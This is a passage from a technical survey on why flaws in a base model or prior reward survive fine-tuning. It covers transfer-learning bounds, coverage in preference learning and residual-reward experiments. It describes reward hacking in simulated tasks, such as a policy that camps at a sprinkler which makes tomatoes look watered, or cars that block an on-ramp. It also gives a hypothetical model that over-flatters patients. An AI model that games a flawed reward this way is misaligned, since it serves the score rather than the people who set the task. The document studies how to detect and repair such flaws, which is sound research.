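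$$R(h)\le \hat R_{\mathrm{loo}}(h)+O\!\left(\frac{R_{\mathrm{src}}^{1/4}}{\sqrt{m\delta}\;\lambda^{0.75}}\right),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The proof relies on *stability*. If omitting one example barely changes the predictor, the leave-one-out error must be close to the true risk. The theorem behind this bound, which Wang (2018), in *Theoretical Guarantees of Transfer Learning*, restates, limits the average squared gap between the two errors. Turning that average into a probability is expensive, and raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% makes the last term ten times as large.

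Their later *Fast Rates* paper uses the ordinary training error and allows other smooth losses, as well as several bases combined with weights. With probability at least $1-e^{-\eta}$,

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+O\!\left(\frac{\kappa R_{\mathrm{src}}}{\lambda\sqrt m}+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{B\,R_{\mathrm{src}}}{m\lambda}}+\frac{M\eta}{m\log\!\big(1+\sqrt{M\eta/u}\big)}\right).$$

The number $\kappa$ relates the maximum curvature of the loss to the minimum curvature of $\Omega$. $B$ limits the weights on the bases, $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\eta$ sets the confidence, with $\eta=3$ giving 95%. The term $u$ is $R_{\mathrm{src}}(m+\kappa\sqrt m/\lambda)+\kappa\sqrt{R_{\mathrm{src}}mB/\lambda}$, which falls to zero as the source risk does.

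### How source risk sets the speed of learning

A perfect base has a source risk of zero, so every term in the second bound after the training error vanishes and the training error equals the true risk. This happens because a correction of zero already has no loss and no penalty, so the learner outputs it. With squared loss, the source risk can be zero only if the task has no noise and the base has already solved it.

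At the other extreme, a useless base outputs zero for every input, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/(\lambda\sqrt m)$, the usual rate for regularised learning without a base. Wang credits the 2013 analysis with showing that the method resists *negative transfer*, where using a base gives a worse result than starting afresh. That is true of the rate, but a bad base can still increase the error at any given amount of data. In the earlier example with a single flaw of 3, the pull towards the base more than doubled the error.

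For a good but imperfect base with source risk $R_{\mathrm{src}}$, the gap between training error and risk shrinks like $1/m$ until the number of examples $m$ reaches about $1/R_{\mathrm{src}}$, and like $1/\sqrt m$ after that. If the source risk is 0.01, the rate changes at about 100 examples, ignoring constants. Halving the gap takes twice as much data before that point and four times as much after it.

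A good base speeds up learning because it limits how large the correction can be. A correction of zero gives the learner's objective the value $\hat R(h_b)$, and the chosen correction can't do worse, so $\lambda\,\Omega(\hat w)\le\hat R(h_b)$. With $\Omega(w)=\|w\|^2$,

$$\|\hat w\|\le\sqrt{\hat R(h_b)/\lambda}.$$

A cap on the correction leaves fewer corrections to choose from and so less room for overfitting. *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses* (Aghbalou and Staerman, 2023) uses such a cap to extend the theory to common classification losses.

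The cap on the correction's norm also limits how much of a flaw the learner can repair. Suppose the base is off by 1 on 0.01% of the correction data and exactly right on the rest. Its average squared loss is 0.0001, so with $\lambda=0.01$ the correction's norm is at most 0.1. If no input's feature vector is longer than 1, the correction can't change any output by more than 0.1, and at least 90% of the flaw remains. If the flawed inputs lie along a feature direction that no other inputs use, ridge leaves about 99%. Low source risk helps keep average error low, but when the risk is low because a flaw is rare, the cap guarantees that most of the flaw survives unless the developer weakens the penalty.

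### What the bounds leave out

The *Fast Rates* paper has a second theorem, which compares the learner with the best correction whose size is at most $\tau$. It limits the *excess risk*,

$$R(h)-\min_{\Omega(w)\le\tau}R\big(\langle w,\cdot\rangle+h_b\big),$$

which also shrinks like $1/m$ if the source risk is small enough. Flaws outside the correction class are already part of the second term, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to shrink.

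For example, a base model might flatter patients by 2 points too much and treat clinicians correctly, with the two groups equally common. If fine-tuning can only learn one shift for everybody, the best shift under squared loss is −1. The excess risk is then zero because no other single shift does better, but patients still get 1 point too much flattery and answers to clinicians are now 1 point too blunt.

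Two bases can also have the same source risk but distribute their errors differently. One might make mistakes on a random 0.1% of inputs, while another fails on every question from a group making up 0.1% of use. If the loss counts mistakes, both have a source risk of 0.001, and the bounds treat them identically. If fine-tuning leaves the second base's failure untouched, that failure adds only 0.001 to the final risk. This would be hard to notice in ordinary testing, since the score of a model that is right 90% of the time varies by about 0.01 between random tests of 1,000 questions.

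### A base used outside its training distribution

The bounds so far assume that the correction data and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. A different result applies to a base trained on one distribution, $P$, and used without correction on another, $Q$. Ben-David and colleagues published it in its standard form in 2010, and Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, count it among the founding results of their field. For a classifier $h$ from a class $\mathcal H$ that gives yes-or-no answers,

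$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+\varepsilon^*.$$

The first term is the base's error on the kind of data it trained on. The second measures how differently the classifiers in $\mathcal H$ can behave on the two distributions:

$$d(P,Q)=2\max_{g,g'\in\mathcal H}\big|\Pr_Q(g\ne g')-\Pr_P(g\ne g')\big|.$$

The third, $\varepsilon^*$, is the smallest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ can achieve on the two distributions. If $h^*$ is that classifier, the proof takes one line:

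$$R_Q(h)\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_Q(h\ne h^*)\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_P(h\ne h^*)+\tfrac12d\le R_Q(h^*)+R_P(h^*)+R_P(h)+\tfrac12d.$$

A developer can estimate $d$ without any labels by training a classifier to tell inputs from $P$ apart from inputs from $Q$. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it separates them perfectly. At 2, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The estimate depends heavily on the classifier. In an illustration by Redko and colleagues, a linear classifier can't separate two mixed samples that a nonlinear one separates fairly well. Language models can easily tell English from another language, so for the health assistant, $d$ would be close to 2 even if the base handled doses perfectly in both.

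Estimating $\varepsilon^*$ requires labels from $Q$. For dose units, $\varepsilon^*$ is probably close to zero, since surely some classifier gets the unit right in every language. But the base model may not be that classifier.

### The coverage bound

A simpler bound compares the correction data with use directly. Let $P(x)$ now be the share of the correction distribution that consists of input $x$, $Q(x)$ its share of use, and $e(x)\ge0$ the tuned model's error on it. Then

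$$R_Q=\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\,e(x)\le C\,R_P,\qquad C=\max_x\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The density ratio of an input is its density in use divided by its density in the correction distribution. The model's error in use is at most the largest density ratio times its error on the correction distribution. If some input occurs in use but never in the correction distribution, the largest ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

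Suppose the health assistant has slightly better data than before, with dose questions in the affected language making up 0.01% of the correction distribution, or an average of 2 in 20,000 pairs. If they make up 1% of use, the ratio of their share in use to their share in the correction distribution is 100. An error rate of 0.1% on the correction distribution then guarantees only that the error rate in use is at most 10%.

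The 10% limit is too high for use as a whole, because dose questions make up only 1% of use and so can add at most 1 percentage point to the overall error. A more careful calculation lowers the limit to about 1.1%. But 10% is too low a limit for the dose questions themselves, since the model could get all of them wrong and still have an error rate of only 0.01% on the correction distribution, well within the measured 0.1%.

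To guarantee at most 5% error on the dose questions from the overall error rate alone, the developer would need to show that the overall rate on the correction distribution is below 0.0005%. At 95% confidence, that takes about 600,000 randomly chosen test questions, all answered correctly. If the developer tests randomly chosen dose questions directly, about 60 correct answers without a mistake are enough for the same guarantee.

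### Two worlds that the data cannot tell apart

A better algorithm can't make up for a complete lack of coverage. Let $U$ be a set of inputs that never occur in the correction data, each with two possible answers. Suppose the base model's answers on $U$ are all correct in one possible world and all wrong in another. The two worlds are the same outside $U$, so they produce the same correction data.

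1. Any given set of correction data is equally likely in the two worlds, so the learner produces the same predictor in both. (If training involves randomness, it produces the same predictors with the same probabilities.)
2. Suppose the result keeps the base's answer on some input in $U$ with probability $p$. Its error there is $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second.
3. The two errors add up to 1. The same is true of the average error over $U$, so it is at least 50% in one of the worlds.

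If $U$ makes up a share $q$ of use, no learner can guarantee an overall error below $q/2$. If $U$ consists of dose questions that make up 1% of use, this limit is only 0.5%, but it means half of the dose answers are wrong. A correction-only learner that leaves $U$ alone has $p=1$, so its answers there are all correct if the base was right and all wrong otherwise. Keeping the base's answer is reasonable where the base is usually right, but the correction data provide no evidence that it is.

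The proof holds for a learner of any size or computing power, and for any amount of correction data from outside $U$. Unlabelled questions from use don't help either, because the two worlds contain the same questions and differ only in the answers. Redko and colleagues list five published impossibility results for learners without labels from the distribution of use. Even when the correction distribution includes a rare type of question, a sample can miss it by chance. If dose questions are 0.01% of the distribution, a sample of 20,000 pairs has about a 14% chance of containing none.

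### What extra assumptions buy

A useful guarantee for uncovered inputs requires an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds. One candidate is *smoothness*, the assumption that the tuned model's error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. If the error is $e$ at a covered input, it is then at most $e+Lr$ at an uncovered input a distance $r$ away. With $e=0.05$, $L=2$ and $r=0.1$, the bound is 0.25.

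This could work well for a reworded dose question. For the same question in another language, whether it works depends on how we measure distance. The two texts may share almost no letters while the network's internal representations of them are close together. Choosing a distance that makes them close amounts to assuming that the correction will transfer.

**Shared features** can do more. If the remaining error is a weighted sum of features $\phi(x)$, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

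$$e(x)^2\le D^2(x)\,\mathbb E_P[e^2],\qquad D^2(x)=\phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x),$$

where $\Sigma=\mathbb E_P[\phi\phi^\top]$ records how much the data vary in each direction. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use a more general version of $D^2$ to measure how well accuracy on the data carries over to a particular input and response.

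In a constructed example, the mean squared error on the correction distribution is 0.001, and dose questions in every language use the same feature. If that feature has the value 1 in 5% of the data and is uncorrelated with the others, then $D^2=20$, and the model is off by at most 0.14 on a dose question in any language. If the affected language instead has a separate feature that appears in 0.01% of the data, $D^2$ is 10,000 and the error limit is about 3.2. If that feature never appears, the error has no limit. Shared features can therefore give a strong guarantee without any examples in the affected language, but only if the network handles doses the same way across languages, which the developer doesn't know.

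The coverage bound can be much too pessimistic when a class has structure of this kind. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) describes two sets of inputs spread over concentric spheres of different sizes. The sets share no inputs, so the density ratio is infinite. But a flat boundary through the centre classifies points by their direction alone, so its error is the same on either sphere, and data from one are as good as data from the other.

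They replace the ratio with a *transfer exponent* $\rho$. Writing $\mathcal E$ for error above that of the best classifier in the class, they require

$$c\,\mathcal E_P(h)\ge\mathcal E_Q(h)^\rho\quad\text{for every }h\text{ in the class},$$

where $P$ is now the source data and $Q$ is use. The larger $\rho$ is, the less a low error on $P$ implies about error on $Q$. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets this as an effective sample size: $n$ source examples are worth about $n^{1/\rho}$ examples from use. A million source examples would be worth 1,000 at $\rho=2$ and only 100 at $\rho=3$.

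Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, if the same classifier is best on both distributions, no learner can improve on the more informative of the two samples by more than a constant factor in the worst case. So at $\rho=3$, 1,000 good correction examples could be more informative than all the source data. Like the two-worlds argument, the proof uses possible worlds that look almost alike in both samples but require different classifiers, though it uses many of them. If the best source classifier makes extra errors in use, those errors add to the total, and source data can't remove them.

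Their later paper, *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024), finds cases where the two samples together are much better than either alone. Suppose an image classifier can do equally well on the source data by recognising objects or by recognising the colour of the background, but only the first method works in deployment. A few examples from deployment are enough to rule out background colour, and the plentiful source data can then settle the details of recognising objects. A flaw of this kind may therefore take only a few new examples to fix. The paper also proves that such gains are impossible with a convex loss and a convex class of predictors, as in linear regression.

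Fine-tuning has a weaker guarantee than this example might suggest. Hanneke and Kpotufe find that training first on source data and then on target data can do as well as training on the better of the two samples alone, provided the source and target distributions share a best predictor. If they don't, this approach risks negative transfer, where the source data makes the result worse. Hanneke and Kpotufe construct methods that avoid negative transfer without knowing how the distributions are related, but describe these methods as mostly theoretical.

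### Coverage in preference learning

Preference training needs coverage of responses as well as prompts. Developers often draw the responses in their preference data from the base model, in which case the relevant ratio compares the best policy under the KL penalty with the base:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can be as high as $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. A weak penalty makes it easier to override the base model's tendencies, but the learner may then have to evaluate responses that the base model hardly ever produced.

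Zhao and colleagues prove that coverage of the best policy is sufficient and necessary for the fastest learning rate from a fixed dataset. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) works out the rates for a table with $S$ prompts, $A$ possible responses and no generalisation between entries. With $n$ examples, the shortfall from the best policy is about $SAC/(\beta n)$ when the penalty is strong and $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ when it is weak. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

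The algorithm that achieves these rates is *pessimistic*. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimated reward, and the penalty is largest for responses with little data. Two responses with no data get the same low score, so even this nearly optimal algorithm leaves their odds relative to each other as they were in the base model.

A small shortfall doesn't show that a flaw has gone, because all these results measure the shortfall from the KL-penalised optimum, whose log-odds include those of the base model.

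Sampling new responses during training can improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that repeatedly samples responses from the current model and gets new preferences on them. As the model improves, it produces good responses more often, so each batch is more informative than the last. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, this method needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the worst case, any method limited to samples from the original base needs a number proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 5 and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000.

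Kim and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and they require each batch to be large enough for the first update to help. Their $C$ measures coverage of features, which can be far better than the largest density ratio suggests. But the prompts come from the same distribution throughout, so if the original prompts included no dose questions in the affected language, the method would not produce any.

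Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, study when an imperfect model is a good source of training data. They prove that a policy's coverage of the best policy improves as its KL-penalised score rises. The guarantee depends strongly on the penalty strength, $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, if a policy's score is within $0.01\beta$ of the best, the upper bound on its coverage coefficient, where 1 is perfect, is about 1.09 for $\beta=1$ and nearly 5 million for $\beta=0.1$. They recommend borrowing from whichever available policy scores highest, but a policy with a high average score can still fail on a small group of prompts.

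Some results relax the coverage requirement without removing it. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) requires coverage only for policies within a set KL distance of the reference model, a condition no stricter than covering every policy. For tasks with many steps, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still assumes that the data cover the situations and actions of the best policy.

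### Are the bounds tight enough for large networks?

Usually they aren't. A standard bound for classifiers uses the *VC dimension* $v$, the largest number of examples that a class can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between risk and training error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac4m\left(v\ln\frac{2em}{v}+\ln\frac4\delta\right)}.$$

The rank-8 update to a single matrix described earlier has 65,536 trainable parameters, and a linear classifier through the origin with that many weights has a VC dimension of 65,536. Reducing the gap to 10 percentage points would take about 260 million labelled examples, but the health assistant has 20,000.

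Kuzborskij and Orabona limit the size of the correction instead of counting parameters, so their bound can be useful even with a huge number of weights. But it covers only corrections that are linear in fixed features. It could apply to a linear reward layer on top of a frozen network, but extending it to a network whose features change during training would require a further argument. The bound also contains unspecified constants, which make it hard to calculate for a real system.

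*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bound that is too loose. The paper studies *best-of-N sampling*, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. For a shortfall of $\varepsilon$, the necessary $N$ is roughly $\exp(D_{\mathrm{KL}}/\varepsilon)$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the training distribution and the model. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, so a shortfall of 0.1 would require about $e^{100}$ samples, far more than anyone could draw.

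In models trained on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew with response length, but coverage hardly changed and best-of-N sampling worked. These models were much better than the bound suggested. Measuring coverage directly would avoid the bound's loose step, but it requires the true probabilities behind the training data, which are normally unknown. One exception is when a model learns from a teacher network whose probabilities the developer can compute.

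## Learning a residual reward

Because these bounds are loose, experiments are often a better guide to which flaws a correction removes. Robot simulators suit such experiments well because they can compute the intended reward, which researchers can hide from the learner and then use to score the result.

To learn a residual reward, a developer chooses a prior reward, what the residual can express, which behaviour people will judge, and a loss. Making any of these choices poorly leaves its own kind of flaw, which a check of the trained policy may not catch.

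### The prior reward

The prior reward corresponds to the base model's objective. The robot acts on this reward from the start of training, so the prior affects both the final reward and the behaviour that people get to compare.

Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of prior on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot arm had to press a button, sweep a puck into a hole, open a door or unlock one. Two others repeated the button and puck tasks with camera images as input, and in the last two a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to walk. All three kinds of prior generally improved on PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward from preferences alone. A reward written by GPT-5 did best on the arm tasks without cameras, and a reward learned from demonstrations did best on those with cameras. In the walking tasks, the robots learned more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with a simple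 rule to stay upright.

The reward that GPT-5 wrote for the two-legged robot shows why. It added up points for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still earned half the maximum reward. The task's true reward multiplies speed by posture, and gives the same robot only a sixth of the maximum. The correction learned from preferences had to cancel the reward for standing still before the robot could learn to walk.

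A prior that is wrong everywhere can be easy to correct. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward for pressing a button, a robot trained on that prior alone learned nothing useful, but one trained with the residual model still reached 100% success. The residual network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that low values go with preferred behaviour and apply that rule everywhere. On the door-unlocking task, the residual model also overcame a reversed prior, but it learned more slowly than PEBBLE did with no prior. The learner can't correct a flaw confined to a few situations with one such rule, because it has to find each of those situations first.

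### What the residual can express

Cao and colleagues write the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big),$$

and justify it with Bayes' rule. Before seeing any preferences, they assume that the true reward follows a bell curve centred on the prior $r^0$ with variance $\sigma^2$. After seeing preference data $\mathcal D$, the logarithm of a reward's probability is, apart from a constant,

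$$\log p(\mathcal D\mid r)-\frac{(r-r^0)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\log p(\mathcal D\mid r^0+r')-\frac{(r')^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The most probable reward therefore balances the fit to the preferences against the squared size of the residual. This is the ridge penalty again, and it would leave part of every flaw uncorrected. (One intermediate line of the published derivation has a plus sign before the penalty, but the final objective is right.)

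In practice, they replace the penalty with a cap. A tanh function at the end of the network keeps the residual between −1 and 1, with no penalty for corrections inside that range. On any step, the residual can change the gap between two actions by at most 2. To keep the prior small enough for the residual to correct, they divide it by its standard deviation whenever that exceeds 1.

Rescaling doesn't protect against a rare, large error. Suppose a prior wrongly gives a bonus of 10 on 0.1% of steps and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is only about 0.32, so it isn't rescaled. The residual can lower the bonus by 1 and raise the reward on all other steps by 1, which leaves a gap of 8, or 80% of the original error. The robot might still learn to avoid the bonus if that earned it extra reward over many other steps.

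Retraining a whole reward network can work worse than learning a residual. Cao and colleagues also took a reward network trained on demonstrations and retrained all of it on preferences. This reached 20% success on the button task, compared with 100% when they froze the same reward and learned a residual. The gradient fell to almost zero as soon as they switched from the demonstration loss to the preference loss. The network then stopped learning, so its flaws survived even though retraining could in principle have corrected them.

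MEReQ has a narrower correction class. It learns only the weights $\theta$ on a list of features $f$ that the developer supplies, such as which lane a car is in. Chen and colleagues add $\theta\cdot f$ to the base's reward $r_{\mathrm{base}}$ and assume that the expert follows a path $\xi$ with probability

$$p(\xi\mid\theta)=\frac{p(\xi)\exp\big(r_{\mathrm{base}}(\xi)+\theta\cdot f(\xi)\big)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

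Here $r_{\mathrm{base}}(\xi)$ and $f(\xi)$ are totals along the path, $p(\xi)$ is the path's probability before taking rewards into account, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For an observed expert path $\xi_e$, the slope of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(\xi_e\mid\theta)=f(\xi_e)-\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p(\cdot\mid\theta)}\big[f(\xi)\big].$$

The base's reward for the expert's path has dropped out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. The base's reward still affects the second term, the average of the features under the best policy for the combined reward. But residual Q-learning can find that policy from the base's probabilities alone, and running the policy in a simulator gives the average. MEReQ alternates between adjusting the weights and updating the policy, so it never needs $r_{\mathrm{base}}$.

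A flaw can survive fine-tuning if the developer leaves the relevant feature off the list, because learning compares the policy with the expert only on listed features. Suppose a base policy drives in the wrong lane and follows other cars too closely, but the developer lists only the lane. Even if the expert leaves a larger gap at every intervention, no weight corresponds to that gap, so the car will learn to change lanes but keep tailgating, unless changing lanes happens to widen the gap.

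Chen and colleagues didn't test this situation. In their highway simulation, the base model's reward penalises collisions and encourages speed. The expert's reward has the same two terms plus one for keeping to the right-hand lane, and they gave MEReQ the feature it needed to learn that extra term.

### Which behaviour people judge

MEReQ gets its data from a human or simulated expert who watches the policy and takes over when it does something wrong. Chen and colleagues compared MEReQ with standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the expert's whole reward. They counted how many steps of expert control each method needed before the expert was in control less than 5% of the time.

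| Task | MEReQ | Whole reward, starting from the base policy | Whole reward, starting from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated expert | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Pushing a bottle, simulated expert | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human expert | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Pushing a bottle, human expert | 423 | 564 | 879 |

Learning only the difference saved expert time on every task. Some of the savings are uncertain because the 95% intervals for the first two methods overlap on the simulated bottle task, and the human results come from only three trials per method.

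A flaw can also survive because nobody objects to it. MEReQ treats the earlier part of every uninterrupted stretch as an example of what the expert wants, and leaves out the last part before a takeover. This gives the learner many examples that require no expert control to collect. Without them, MEReQ needed 3,338 steps of expert control on the simulated bottle task instead of 2,342, though removing them made no clear difference on the simulated highway.

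But a lack of intervention is only weak evidence that the expert approves. On the simulated highway, the expert takes over when the learner, for two steps in a row, chooses actions that the expert would choose less than about 20% of the time. The car has five possible actions, so an expert with no preference would choose each one 20% of the time. If the learner habitually chooses an action that the expert would choose only a quarter of the time, the expert doesn't intervene, and MEReQ counts the habit as good.

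These examples can pull the learner's target towards what the policy already does. In a constructed example, the expert drives in the right-hand lane 90% of the time, and the policy does so 30% of the time when uninterrupted. If the data contain three times as much uninterrupted driving as expert driving, the learner's target is the weighted average, 45%. Later rounds can raise the target, but only if the expert keeps intervening. Learning from users' complaints would carry the same risk for the health assistant. A patient who can't recognise a wrong dose unit won't complain about it, so the error would count as approved.

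When people give preferences, they judge both sides of every comparison, but some of their judgements are wrong. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on the button task. In one setting, the simulated judge made mistakes mainly when two clips were similar in quality. In the others, it gave the wrong answer on a random 10% or 15% of comparisons, however obvious the better clip was. The table shows the final success rates.

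| Method | Unreliable on close calls | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5's prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The runs in the first column aren't comparable with those in the other two, because they used a different underlying method and trained for longer. A good prior compensated for a moderate number of wrong labels, but not when 15% of the labels were wrong. A learner that changes the prior only when the preferences require it is also less affected by wrong labels, and for the same reason it keeps flaws in the prior that the labels seldom contradict.

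### Which side of a comparison to change

When a preference contradicts the prior, the learner can raise the reward of the preferred behaviour, lower the reward of the other, or do both. The usual preference loss doesn't distinguish between these options, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that the choice matters. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well by exploiting mistakes in the reward, and these mistakes usually consist of rewarding something too highly. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), therefore favours lowering rewards over raising them.

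PBRR divides the comparisons into a set $\mathcal D^+$, where the original prior ranks the two paths as people do, and a set $\mathcal D^-$, where it doesn't. Writing $g(\tau)$ for the total correction along a path $\tau$, it minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pref}}(r^0+g)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-}g(\tau_{\mathrm{preferred}})^2.$$

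The first term is the usual preference loss. The second discourages corrections when the prior already ranks the two paths correctly. The third discourages raising the reward of the preferred path when the prior ranks them wrongly, so the correction mainly lowers the reward of the other path. Both penalties weaken as the number of agreeing pairs grows, so the data can eventually outweigh them.

PBRR also changes what people compare. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and collects people's preferences between that policy's paths and those of a *reference policy*, which may be crude. A constructed example with four options shows how the loss and the comparisons work together. In it, the reference policy always picks B.

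| Option | Prior reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 8 |

The first policy picks A, but people prefer B. The usual loss might lower A's score by 4 and raise B's by 4. B would then have the highest score, 7, and the policy would copy the reference. PBRR instead lowers A's score to below 3 and leaves B's score unchanged. This single comparison removes a serious flaw, and the next policy picks C, which is better than B.

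But now people prefer C to B, and the prior ranks them the same way. PBRR therefore makes no correction, and the policy never tries D, the best option. As in the two-worlds argument, the comparisons would be the same if D were the worst. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case. PBRR is good at finding behaviour that the prior overrates, because the policy learns to produce it, but it can miss behaviour that the prior underrates.

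They also prove that if a further round of repair no longer changes the best policy for the repaired reward, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof uses *regret*, which measures how far the choices along a path fall short of the best available ones. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its paths have no regret under that reward, and no reference path can do better. The labels make the repaired reward rank these paths in the same order as the true reward, so no reference path does better under the true reward either.

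This guarantee holds only if the labels are free of noise and reflect regret, people compare every path of one policy with every path of the other, and the repaired reward fits every label. The experiments instead used noisy labels based on total reward, and only a sample of paths. The guarantee is also modest, since option C in the example satisfies it even though D is much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a stronger result for a version of PBRR that sometimes compares more informative pairs of policies, but they tested that version only on problems with six states.

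### Four tasks built around reward hacking

The main experiments used four tasks in which optimising the prior leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Flaw in the prior reward | What the policy does | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
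| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway stays fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | 361 |

PBRR's final policy was better than its reference policy on all four tasks. On every task except traffic, PBRR did significantly better than each competing method in at least one round. No competing method did significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first preferences came in.

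The residual reward model of Cao and colleagues, one of the competing methods, often did badly. On the tomato task, its first policy headed straight for the sprinkler. People could compare only different trips to the sprinkler, and they preferred the trips that watered more tomatoes on the way. The residual learned to reward watering the three tomatoes along that route, so the next policy went there too. It never explored the top half of the grid, where there were more tomatoes.

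This seems to contradict the robustness that Cao and colleagues found, even with a reversed prior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot-arm priors already led to useful progress, giving people behaviour worth comparing. This is probably part of the explanation, since a robot that moves its hand towards a button will sometimes touch it even without a residual.

This can't be the whole answer, though. On the camera tasks, robots trained on the hand-written or GPT-5 priors alone hardly ever succeeded, but adding a residual solved both tasks. The reversed prior didn't help with progress either.

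The timing of the comparisons may matter as much. Cao and colleagues ask for preferences throughout training, usually every 5,000 steps on the arm tasks, and draw the clips from a store of past behaviour that includes clumsy attempts from before the robot settled on a strategy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect paths only after training a policy on the current reward, by which time the policy may do nothing but visit the sprinkler.

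The robot clips people compare are also shorter, lasting 50 steps, while the paths in the reward-hacking tasks last 100 to 1,920 steps. One preference between two long paths reveals little about which step made the difference. Neither study varied timing and length separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

The results show that both of PBRR's changes matter. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the plain residual model PBRR's loss but kept the model's original way of choosing comparisons, it needed more preferences than PBRR on every task except traffic. When they kept PBRR's comparisons but used the usual loss, performance was less stable and lower on all four tasks. On the tomato task, that version learned to copy the reference policy, much like the policy that settles on B in the example above.

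The reference policy doesn't have to be good. PBRR did about as well with a randomly initialised one, apparently because random behaviour still differs from what the prior encourages. But the guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy then means very little, since a random policy is easy to match.

PBRR didn't recover near-optimal performance on the tomato task when a randomly initialised network supplied the prior reward. Cao and colleagues found that their method could handle random priors, but they describe the prior as a random value, which may mean fresh noise at every step. Such noise would mostly average out over a clip, whereas a random network repeats the same errors every time.

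### Checking the repaired reward

For a developer who learns from interventions, a low intervention rate can be a misleading sign of success. On the simulated bottle task, Chen and colleagues compared policies that had each reduced the expert's share of control to 10% or less. The expert's average reward was −116. MEReQ scored −141, and the two methods that infer the whole reward scored −214 and −231. The policies had similarly low intervention rates despite these differences because the simulated expert stepped in only for specific problems, such as pushing the bottle too high up.

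After MEReQ's correction, the policy differed most from the expert in how sharply the arm accelerated. The base and expert rewards put the same weight on acceleration, so the residual had nothing to correct there. The difference must come from another part of the process, such as imperfect training of the policy. A developer who tested only the features in the residual would miss it.

A repaired reward can also fail when a new policy optimises it harder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The preferences covered only the behaviour of earlier policies, and the longer training probably led to behaviour that nobody had judged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training for no longer than during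 the repair, which avoids the remaining flaw but doesn't remove it.

Most of these tests rely on a known true reward, which may not match what people want. In a study with five volunteers, Cao and colleagues found that a clip with a higher true reward can still look clumsy, and that most volunteers preferred the other clip when it did.

### Correcting actions instead of rewards

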